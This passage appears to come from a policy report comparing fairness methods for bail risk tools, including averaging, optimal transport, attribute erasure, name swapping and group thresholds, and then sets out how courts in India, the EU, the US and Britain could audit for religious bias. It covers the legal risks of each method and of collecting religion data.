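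The strongest objection to the corrected model is that the county would be using race to change who goes to jail, which a census question does not do. In New York, the corrected model gave defendants with a drink-driving charge 0.8 points less credit than the blind model. A white defendant pushed over the threshold by that difference could say that he would be at home if the county had not consulted anyone's race. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, write that "in a very real sense" the process explicitly discriminates by group to prevent discrimination. A judge who agreed would apply strict scrutiny, and the Harvard admissions ruling, which came three years after Yang and Dobbie's article, suggests that good intentions would not satisfy it.

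The county's best answer is that a Black defendant with the same charge loses the same 0.8 points. The extra credit existed only because drink-driving charges were more common among white defendants, so neither defendant had earned it. This seems persuasive, but much would depend on why the county chose the model. Under *Feeney*, a rule that the state adopts because of its effect on a group is intentional discrimination. A county that chose the model to measure the effect of a drink-driving charge correctly would be legally safer than one that chose the same model to release more Black defendants. The white-only model is more vulnerable to challenge because it excludes people's cases from training on account of their race.

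The argument should also apply to religion, which is a suspect ground too. The developer would need training data that recorded or estimated religion, but clerks would not have to ask defendants about it.

### Rewriting one group's records to match another's

A developer can also change the inputs until the groups look alike. The fullest attempt is *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021), which uses data on 300,000 people at their first court appearance in a large American city to predict arrests for violent crime over the next 21 months.

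The first step, as in Yang and Dobbie's second model, was to train on white defendants only. The model used 21 inputs, which excluded race, postcode, employment, marital status, juvenile records and minor offences. It was set to treat a missed violent offender as eight times as bad as a false alarm, so it raised many false alarms. It forecast a violent arrest for 28% of white defendants, although police arrested only 7.5% of them for violence. For Black defendants, it forecast 41%, against an actual 11%. Training on white defendants had not removed the disparity, because the Black defendants were younger on average and had more earlier arrests.

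The next step was optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that three Black defendants have 2, 4 and 9 earlier arrests, and three white defendants have 1, 3 and 5. The method reassigns the white values to the Black defendants so that the sum of the squared changes is as small as it can be:

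- 2 → 1, 4 → 3 and 9 → 5 costs 1 + 1 + 16 = 18.
- 2 → 3, 4 → 1 and 9 → 5 costs 1 + 9 + 16 = 26.

The first assignment requires less total change and keeps the three men in the same order. With 21 inputs, the computer has to adjust each defendant's whole profile at once. Berk and colleagues give the example of an 18-year-old Black defendant with three earlier robbery arrests, whom the model might treat as a 20-year-old with one.

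Solving the transport problem takes so much computer memory that the study could include only 4,000 Black defendants. For new cases, a second model has to estimate how the transport would have changed the defendant's record.

They measured the result with prediction sets, which list every outcome the model cannot confidently rule out. They set the confidence level at 95%.

| What the model could not rule out | White | Black, after transport | Black, as estimated for new cases |
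|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only "no violent arrest" | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Only "violent arrest" | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Either outcome | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The groups match almost perfectly after transport, and nearly as well when the second model estimates the changes. But these figures don't measure how far the gap between 41% and 28% narrowed, because those percentages come from yes-or-no forecasts. An appendix reports nearly identical yes-or-no results for the two groups, but only after the Black defendants' recorded outcomes were transported along with their inputs.

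In an earlier paper, *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, Berk and Kuchibhotla (2020) used a different method to adjust for differences in the groups' records. With a sample of the same size, they reported results "free of any meaningful differences" between the two races.

Nobody knows how accurate the transported scores are for Black defendants. Berk and colleagues say that recorded arrests are the wrong standard, since the method estimates what would happen if the police treated Black people as they treat white people, which nobody can observe. This is a fair point about arrests that reflect policing, but it also means that no data could show the method to be wrong. Some of the extra violence recorded for Black defendants is presumably real, so a court that relied on the transported scores would release some people it should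 have detained.

Berk and colleagues call the change a Pareto improvement (one group gains and no group loses) because white defendants' scores do not change. That holds only if the court has no fixed number of places. If a supervised release programme takes the 500 people with the lowest scores, each Black defendant whose score falls may displace someone else.

In the robbery example, the tool scores a white 18-year-old with three robbery arrests on his actual record, but scores a Black defendant with the same record as if it were milder. This requires using each defendant's race when scoring, so a court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny. Berk and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method "actually might survive", but the Harvard ruling has since made that less likely.

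Religion would raise a further problem because the developer must choose one group as the standard. An American county that altered everyone's records to resemble those of Baptists, for example, would invite a challenge under the Establishment Clause.

### Hiding the attribute while demanding equal rates

One compromise is to use the protected attribute in training to force equal prediction rates, but hide it when the model scores people. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows how this can go wrong, using synthetic data on 2,000 job applicants. In the data, employers had hired purely on experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring.

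In one study, researchers trained a model to hire men and women at similar rates without using anyone's sex as an input. The model did this by favouring applicants with long hair. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would previously have got, while some less experienced men with long hair gained jobs.

The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An ordinary model trained on these data admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The blind parity method raised this to 77.6%, but it rejected 43 people whom the ordinary model would have admitted. Five of them were women who resembled the male applicants in other details, such as country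 and academic interests.

If a developer required a bail model to refuse Hindus and Muslims at the same rate without using religion as an input, the model might favor defendants from mostly Muslim districts. This would benefit Hindus who live there but not Muslims who live elsewhere. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers would also have an incentive to add inputs that indicate group membership but don't help predict the outcome, since these make equal rates easier to reach. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that, once people respond to such incentives, the method may amplify the injustice it is meant to reduce.

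The averaging method also scores people without using their individual attribute, but it sets no target for group rates. It therefore creates no incentive to reward hair length, so this criticism does not apply to it.

Hiding the attribute from a model may not bring much legal protection. If the other inputs completely reveal a defendant's group, a powerful enough model can reproduce any rule that uses the group openly, and Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be just as suspect under the law. An American judge might still find it easier to accept than an open rule, because no defendant could point to a form that recorded his race. A developer who had written down a racial target would lose most of that advantage.

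### Erasing religion from a text model

A developer can also try to delete religion from a language model's internal representation of a case file, the list of numbers from which it makes its prediction:

1. Collect files from people whose religion is known.
2. Train a second classifier to predict religion from the numbers.
3. Find the pattern the classifier relies on, and subtract it from every file.
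4. Repeat until the classifier does no better than guessing.
5. Train the bail model on the numbers that remain.

Another version trains the two models together and penalises the first whenever the second can guess the attribute.

A classifier's failure to predict a protected trait from a model's representation of a text does not prove that the information is gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg used adversarial training to hide traits of tweet writers such as race, sex and age. The classifier used in training ended up doing no better than guessing, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better.

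Information about religion can survive attempts to remove it. Suppose two of the numbers are either both high or both low in Muslim defendants' files, while in Hindu defendants' files one is high and the other low. Each number has the same average in both groups, so a classifier that adds up weighted numbers can't tell the groups apart, and nothing is removed. A classifier that compares the two numbers can still identify every defendant's religion.

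If a method removed all information about religion from the data, any forecast based on that data would have the same distribution in both religious groups. This is demographic parity, and it would follow whether or not the developer wanted it. The model would also have to discard legitimate differences, for example if one group more often faced charges for which the law restricts bail. No published study appears to have measured how much this would reduce accuracy on real bail files.

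This method's legal position in the United States is similar to the averaging method's, since the developer uses religion in training and then alters every file in the same way. But a court would struggle to explain to a defendant what the software had subtracted from his case. India's draft rule against unexplainable AI would count against the method even without the ban on risk scores.

### Training on swapped or masked names

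A simpler approach is to copy each training case, replace the names with names from another religion, keep the outcome and train the model on both versions. Suppose judges refused bail in 60 of 100 cases with Muslim names and 40 of 100 with Hindu names (invented figures). With the copies added, each group of names appears in 200 cases, 100 of which ended in refusal, so the names no longer help the model predict refusal.

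Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied this idea to sex in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), a study of software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They swapped male and female words in the training text and corrected the way the software represented words. Together, these changes removed the bias their test had detected without significantly reducing accuracy on standard benchmarks. That task is much simpler than predicting bail, and there appears to be no comparable result for religion in court files.

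Swapping names can make other proxies stronger. A model trained on the original files can reproduce the judges' bias by putting weight on names, with little or no weight on the district. The name-swapped copies keep their districts, so the district becomes the best remaining clue to religion, and its weight rises towards the full 12 points. Masking names with a label such as "Accused 1" has the same effect. Masking software can also miss names, and even the well-redacted police reports that California prosecutors read contained clues to race.

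A developer could avoid this by leaving the real names in the training files and swapping names only when the model scores a new file. The model would score each file several times, using names associated with different religions, and the scores would be averaged with fixed weights. This applies the averaging method to text, with names standing in for religion. Other signs of religion in the file, such as a mention of a mosque, could still affect the result.

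Swapping or masking names carries little legal risk in the United States, because nobody has to record a defendant's religion and every file gets the same treatment. European law may be stricter, because sorting real people's names by religion beforehand could count as processing religious data, which criminal justice authorities may do only when strictly necessary.

### Separate thresholds

The last method keeps the risk scores unchanged but sets a different detention threshold for each group. A court might detain members of one group at a predicted risk of 40% or higher and members of another at 50% or higher, choosing the thresholds so that the groups have equal detention rates or equal false positive rates.

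Lipton and colleagues prove that setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to reach a given level of parity in prediction rates, provided that the underlying probabilities are right. Narrowing a gap requires changing some decisions, and changing those closest to the threshold reduces accuracy the least. Separate thresholds change only those decisions and keep everyone in order of risk within their own group. A method that is blind to group membership has to change decisions for people who have the relevant proxy, including people far from the threshold.

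With the university applicants, separate thresholds raised women's relative admission rate to 78.3% at the same accuracy as the blind method, and to almost 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point. On a public dataset of credit card defaults, the blind method reduced accuracy from 82% to 74% and slightly widened the gap between the groups, while separate thresholds reached full parity at 74%. In criminal justice, greater parity can also increase crime. The Broward County simulation estimated that equalising detention rates between races would raise violent crime by 9%.

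Separate thresholds are also easy to understand. A legislature could debate whether 40% and 50% were the right figures, which it could hardly do for the settings inside a blind parity method.

Thresholds that differ by group are very vulnerable in court because they use the protected attribute openly, and more directly in the decision than any other method on this list. Of two defendants with the same score of 45%, one can be released and the other jailed because of his race or religion. An American court would apply strict scrutiny, and the averaging method is an obvious less restrictive alternative. Thresholds that differed by sex would face only intermediate scrutiny, and the federal prison tool PATTERN already has separate scales for men and women that work in much the same way.

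British law would treat different thresholds for Hindus and Muslims as direct discrimination, unless the exemption for judicial functions applied. Canada may be the most likely of these countries to allow them, because section 15(2) of its Charter protects programmes that aim to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups. A lower detention rate for Indigenous defendants would fit that description better than one for a religious group whose disadvantage nobody had measured.

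### The methods compared

The legal risks in the table are estimates for race or religion in the United States.

| Method | When it uses the attribute | Measured effect | Main weakness | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with the attribute, then average it out | Training | Black share of New York releases rose from 69.5% to 70.4%; missed court dates barely changed | Near-perfect proxies and biased records | Moderate |
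| Rewrite one group's records | Training and scoring | Forecasts nearly matched between races; accuracy for Black defendants unknown | Same record, different score | High |
| Hide the attribute but demand equal rates | Training | Women's relative admission rate rose from 71.4% to 77.6% | Rewards irrelevant proxies | Moderate |
| Erase it from a text model | Training | A new classifier could still recover traits of people who wrote tweets | Hidden information survives | Moderate |
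| Swap or mask names | Preparing the text | No known figures for bail | Shifts weight to other proxies | Low |
| Set separate thresholds | Each decision | Women's relative admission rate reached almost 100%, for under one point of accuracy | Same score, different decision | Very high |

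## How can discrimination be tested when courts do not record religion?

An audit for religious bias needs data on defendants' religion, which designers withhold from the model. Auditors can ask defendants, link court files to other records, infer religion from names, or rely on a separate body that holds the data. Each method misses or misclassifies some people and creates records that could be used against defendants. European law now permits such testing under strict conditions, while India's draft court rules require audits but don't specify where data on religion should come from. Even with perfect data on religion, an auditor cannot see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, though economists can estimate this from differences between judges.

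### What courts and prisons record

Prisons often ask about religion because they arrange diets, worship and chaplains. Criminal courts rarely have a reason to ask.

| Place | Criminal courts | Prisons |
|---|---|---|
| India | No routine record | Recorded, with totals for each state |
| United States | No routine record | Federal prisons note a prisoner's stated preference |
| England | Ethnicity, but not routinely religion | Recorded, with published totals |
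| European Union | No common record | Varies; France keeps no official count |

In England, the Lammy Review of 2017, a government-commissioned study of how the justice system treats ethnic minorities, recommended that prosecutors and courts start collecting data on religion. The US census cannot supply the missing data for American courts, because it has no question about religion.

Indian prison figures are detailed but unreliable. The Rajya Sabha's *Data on caste and religion of prisoners* (2020), a minister's written answer to the upper house of parliament, gives the number of prisoners of each main religion that every state held from 2014 to 2018. Members had also asked why the national crime bureau left religion and caste out of its annual reports for 2016 and 2017, but the minister gave no reason for the omission, which Deccan Herald also reported.

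In the minister's figures, Muslims made up 28% of Maharashtra's prisoners in 2016 but only 6.5% in 2017. The share fell because the state put 26,155 of its 33,699 prisoners under "others", presumably because it had not classified them. In 2018 its religious categories covered only 8,908 of 35,884 prisoners. If Muslims had kept their 2016 share of Maharashtra's prisoners, the national count of Muslim prisoners in 2018 would have been about 8,000 higher. The state's data still had gaps in 2021. According to The Hindu, it gave no religious breakdown that year of its detainees, who are counted separately from convicts and prisoners awaiting trial.

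Even complete prison figures could not show on their own whether judges discriminate in bail decisions. Muslims were about 26% of prisoners in Uttar Pradesh in 2018, compared with about 19% of the state's population in the 2011 census. The difference could come from arrests, charges, bail rulings or the length of trials. To calculate how often judges refuse Muslims bail, an auditor also needs to know the religion of the people the judges released.

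### Four ways to find out a defendant's religion

The most direct method is to ask defendants their religion. They know it better than any clerk or classifier, but some will decline to answer, and they may differ from those who do answer. In an invented example, judges refuse bail to 50 of 100 Muslim applicants, and a court official asks about religion afterwards. If 40 of the 50 released applicants answer but only 25 of the 50 jailed ones do, the bail refusal rate among those who answer is 25 of 65, or 38%, instead of the true 50%. Asking before the hearing would avoid this error, but the answer might then reach the judge. The court would have to keep it out of the case file, and even then a frightened defendant might not feel free to decline.

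Linking court files to prison or census records avoids asking defendants their religion again. Prison records cover only people who have been in prison, so they leave out many of those who got bail. A census covers nearly everyone, but India's census law keeps individual returns confidential, even from courts. Linking also depends on matching names, which is harder when clerks transliterate the same Muslim name in several ways. The main privacy risk is that officials take the religion someone gave for another purpose, such as a prison diet, and attach it to a criminal case.

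Inferring religion from names takes few resources and works on old cases. Ash and colleagues used this method to study Indian judges, and a bail court could apply it to the names it already has. But the people being classified never agreed to it, and some of the labels will be wrong. A leaked list of defendants' names, addresses and presumed religion could expose them to violence, including those the classifier mislabelled.

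The last option is a trusted third party, such as a statistics office. It holds the data on religion, receives each defendant's score and outcome, and returns only totals for each group, so the court is not given anyone's religion. However, the third party becomes an attractive target for hackers, and small totals can identify people. If a table shows that a magistrate refused bail to the only Jain applicant that month, anyone who knows the applicant's name can work out both the person's religion and the refusal. The office would have to withhold totals for small groups, which are often the ones whose treatment is hardest to check by other means.

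### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose judges refuse bail to 50% of Muslims and 40% of everyone else, a true gap of 10 points. An auditor infers religion from names. Of the people classed as Muslim, 90% are Muslim, and of those classed as non-Muslim, 5% are. All these figures are invented. The auditor would see these refusal rates:

- **Classed as Muslim:** 0.90 × 50% + 0.10 × 40% = 49%
- **Classed as non-Muslim:** 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 40% = 40.5%

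The apparent gap is 8.5 points, because each group contains some people from the other. In general:

apparent gap = true gap × (*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of Muslims among people classed as Muslim, and *b* is their share among people classed as non-Muslim. In the example, 10 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.5. An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can recover the true gap by dividing 8.5 by 0.85. This correction also divides the margin of error by 0.85, which makes the estimate less precise.

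A good classifier distorts the measured gap only slightly when the group is large. In the Indian household survey that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used, their classifier's results with two names imply that *a* was about 0.97 and *b* about 0.004. With those values, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 9.7 points.

The same classifier's "Muslim" labels can be wrong much more often where Muslims are a small share of defendants. Suppose it recognises 90% of Muslims and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as Muslim. The table shows the results for 10,000 defendants in each of two districts, again with invented figures.

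| Invented figures | District with 20% Muslims | District with 2% Muslims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Muslims classed as Muslim | 1,800 | 180 |
| Others classed as Muslim | 160 | 196 |
| *a* | 92% | 48% |
| *b* | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| A true gap of 10 points appears as | 8.9 points | 4.8 points |

In the second district, most of the people classed as Muslim are not Muslim. An auditor who did not correct for these errors might conclude that the district's judges were about half as biased as those in the first, although the true gap is the same in both.

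### When the name attracts harsher treatment

The formula assumes that, among people of the same religion, labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. For example, Muslims whom the classifier mislabels would have to be refused bail at the same rate as Muslims whom it labels correctly. The assumption fails if judges react to names, because judges can infer religion from the same names the classifier uses.

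Suppose that judges know nothing about religion except what a name suggests. They refuse bail to 50% of people with Muslim-sounding names and 40% of everyone else. Such names belong to 90% of Muslims and 5% of others. A classifier that sorts people by the same names would find a gap of 10 points. But the real refusal rates by religion are:

- **Muslims:** 0.90 × 50% + 0.10 × 40% = 49%
- **Everyone else:** 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 40% = 40.5%

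The true gap between the religions is therefore 8.5 points, less than the audit found. If there are half as many Muslims as non-Muslims, *a* and *b* are again 0.90 and 0.05. An auditor who applied the usual correction would divide the measured gap of 10 points by 0.85 and report 11.8, which is even further from the true gap.

For some purposes, 10 points is the better answer. A Hindu whom a judge jails because his name sounds Muslim has also suffered religious discrimination. British law, for example, protects people mistreated because of a religion they are wrongly thought to have. An auditor should therefore say whether a result concerns people's own religion or the religion their names suggest.

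An auditor can test the assumption by asking a sample of defendants about their religion, then comparing the outcomes of those the classifier labelled correctly with the outcomes of those it labelled incorrectly. The sample has to be fairly large, because a good classifier mislabels few people.

### European permission to test for bias

Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives developers and users of AI a broader legal basis for using religious data to detect bias. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An earlier provision covered only developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, such as a probation service, and developers and users of other AI.

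Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and strong security measures, including pseudonyms, protect them.
- Only authorised people have access, with strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- Nobody else receives or gains access to the data.
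- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

A developer can make a good argument that measuring how often a model wrongly labels real Muslims high risk requires real data.

The ban on access by others makes independent audits harder. A developer that holds data on defendants' religion cannot simply send the data to a university to have its results checked. A statistics office that already held the data could do the comparison itself, but it would probably need a separate legal basis. Because of the deletion rule, the organisation also has to set a retention period long enough to finish its study, which might follow people for two years to measure reoffending.

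Article 4a expressly creates no duty for users of high-risk systems to look for bias. Developers of those systems will have such a duty from December 2027, and the amendment lets them use religious data now to prepare.

Data protection law still applies. According to the amendment's preamble, the safeguards ensure compliance with the Law Enforcement Directive and its strict necessity test. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping that standard and clearly limiting the permission's scope, the National Law Review reported. These limits probably also cover religion inferred from names.

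ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a separate EU proposal to amend the general data protection rules to allow for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. Article 4a, by contrast, concerns the deliberate use of such data to find and correct bias.

### Audit duties in India's draft

The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations would require tests for bias but would not give courts a clear way to obtain data on religion. Before adopting an AI system, a court would need an assessment of the risk of bias and of how representative the training data were. Courts would then have to monitor the system continuously and audit it every year. Each High Court would summarise the results in a public annual report.

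Because the draft bans risk scores, these audits would cover other tools, such as software that decides which cases a court hears first. It could keep Muslims in jail longer by giving their bail applications later dates. An auditor could test this by comparing waiting times, which courts can measure for everyone, but the auditor would still need to know which applicants were Muslim.

Three provisions affect how the auditor could find out:

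- Regulation 20(1)(a) bars the use of personal data to test an AI system without prior approval from the responsible court authority.
- Regulation 3(1)(t) limits personal data to what is strictly necessary, and says this applies to audits.
- Regulation 48(4) requires courts to anonymise data before testing, as far as they can without making the data useless for the purpose.

A court could comply by using a classifier to infer religion from names, recording only the religious group, and then deleting the names. Nobody can check the labels after that, so the court should measure the classifier's errors before it deletes the names.

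Requiring audits to stay in-house lowers the risk of a leak, but it prevents a court from using an independent statistics office if that means sending the office case data. The court could instead bring outside specialists onto its own premises, though the ban on sharing data with third parties might prevent that too.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Some tests need only data on the defendant's religion and the decision. An auditor of judgment prediction can compare each forecast with the ruling, because the court rules in every case. An auditor of a risk tool also needs to know what defendants did after release, so they cannot check a "high risk" label for someone who stayed in jail. This is called the selective label problem.

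Mehta (2026), in *India's Undertrial Crisis*, reports that nearly 73% of the country's 511,542 prisoners were awaiting trial. An auditor cannot observe how these people, about 370,000 in all, would have behaved if released. Assuming they would all have offended would make a tool that labelled them high risk look more accurate than it is. Leaving them out would make the results depend on whom the judges chose to release.

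### Learning from lenient judges

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) shows how to measure discrimination without observing what every detained person would have done if released. The method requires only the average risk in each group, which the paper estimates from differences between judges.

The researchers' method depends on courts assigning cases almost at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone, the share of a group's defendants who then missed court would be the group's average risk. No such judge exists, so the researchers extrapolated from the most lenient ones. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group, and 21%, 24% and 27% of those released miss court. A straight line through these figures reaches 30% for a judge who releases everyone.

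The table uses that estimate to compare one judge's treatment of two religious groups.

| Invented figures, for 100 defendants in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released | 84 | 71 |
| Released and missed court | 12 | 15 |
| Would miss court if all were released (estimated) | 20 | 30 |
| **Release rate, among those who would attend** | 72 of 80 = 90% | 56 of 70 = 80% |
| **Release rate, among those who would miss court** | 12 of 20 = 60% | 15 of 30 = 50% |

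The judge releases group A 13 percentage points more often than group B. Among people who would behave the same way if released, the gap is 10 points. The other three points reflect group B's higher average risk.

When the gaps for the two kinds of defendant differ, Arnold and colleagues take a weighted average:

Δ = Δ₀ × (1 − μ) + Δ₁ × μ

Here Δ₀ is the gap among people who would not miss court or be rearrested, Δ₁ is the gap among those who would, and μ is the share of all defendants who would.

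In New York City arraignments between 2008 and 2013, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the method's most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About 87% of judges contributed to the disparity, and it was larger among stricter judges.

Arnold and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for criminal record or type of charge in their main estimate. Adjusting for them reduced the estimate from 4.2 points to 3.5. A judge may discriminate indirectly by giving a criminal record more weight than it deserves, and comparing only people with the same record would hide that. Similarly, adjusting for the defendant's district could hide religious discrimination by a judge who distrusted people from mostly Muslim areas.

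The method does not correct for bias that arises before the bail hearing. If heavier policing inflates one religious group's rearrest rate, some of the judge's harsher treatment of that group will look justified. The extrapolation could also be wrong if the people whom even lenient judges detain are much riskier than the straight line predicts.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, a companion paper by the same three economists, extends the method to algorithms that recommend bail decisions. An auditor can get the algorithm's recommendation for every defendant, including those in jail, but still has to estimate each group's average conduct and how closely the recommendations track it.

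### When a group is too small

This method may not work for small religious minorities. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) could not use it for immigrants because the sample had too few judges and too few cases per judge. If a judge releases eight members of a religion and two miss court, those cases provide almost no information about the group's risk. Combining several religions would enlarge the sample but could hide harsh treatment of one of them.

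*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each person's risk from everything on record, comparing people from different groups who have the same estimated risk, and then calculating how far errors in the risk estimates could change the result. This method does not require cases to be randomly assigned to judges.

A study of 2.2 million police stops in New York found that police frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians 13 to 14 percentage points more often than white pedestrians. Adjusting for everything recorded about the stop reduced the gap to three or four points, but adjusting only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon raised it to about 15 points. Officers learned whether someone had a weapon mainly by frisking them, so the risk estimates could be wrong. Large gaps remained even if the estimates were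 off by an average of half the overall weapon recovery rate, which was 1.7% of frisks.

A bail auditor could use the same approach for a religion with few defendants per judge. The approach requires detailed records, and the range of possible answers could be wide if judges saw important facts that the records left out. The auditor would still need to know each defendant's religion, so errors in labels inferred from names would affect this result too.
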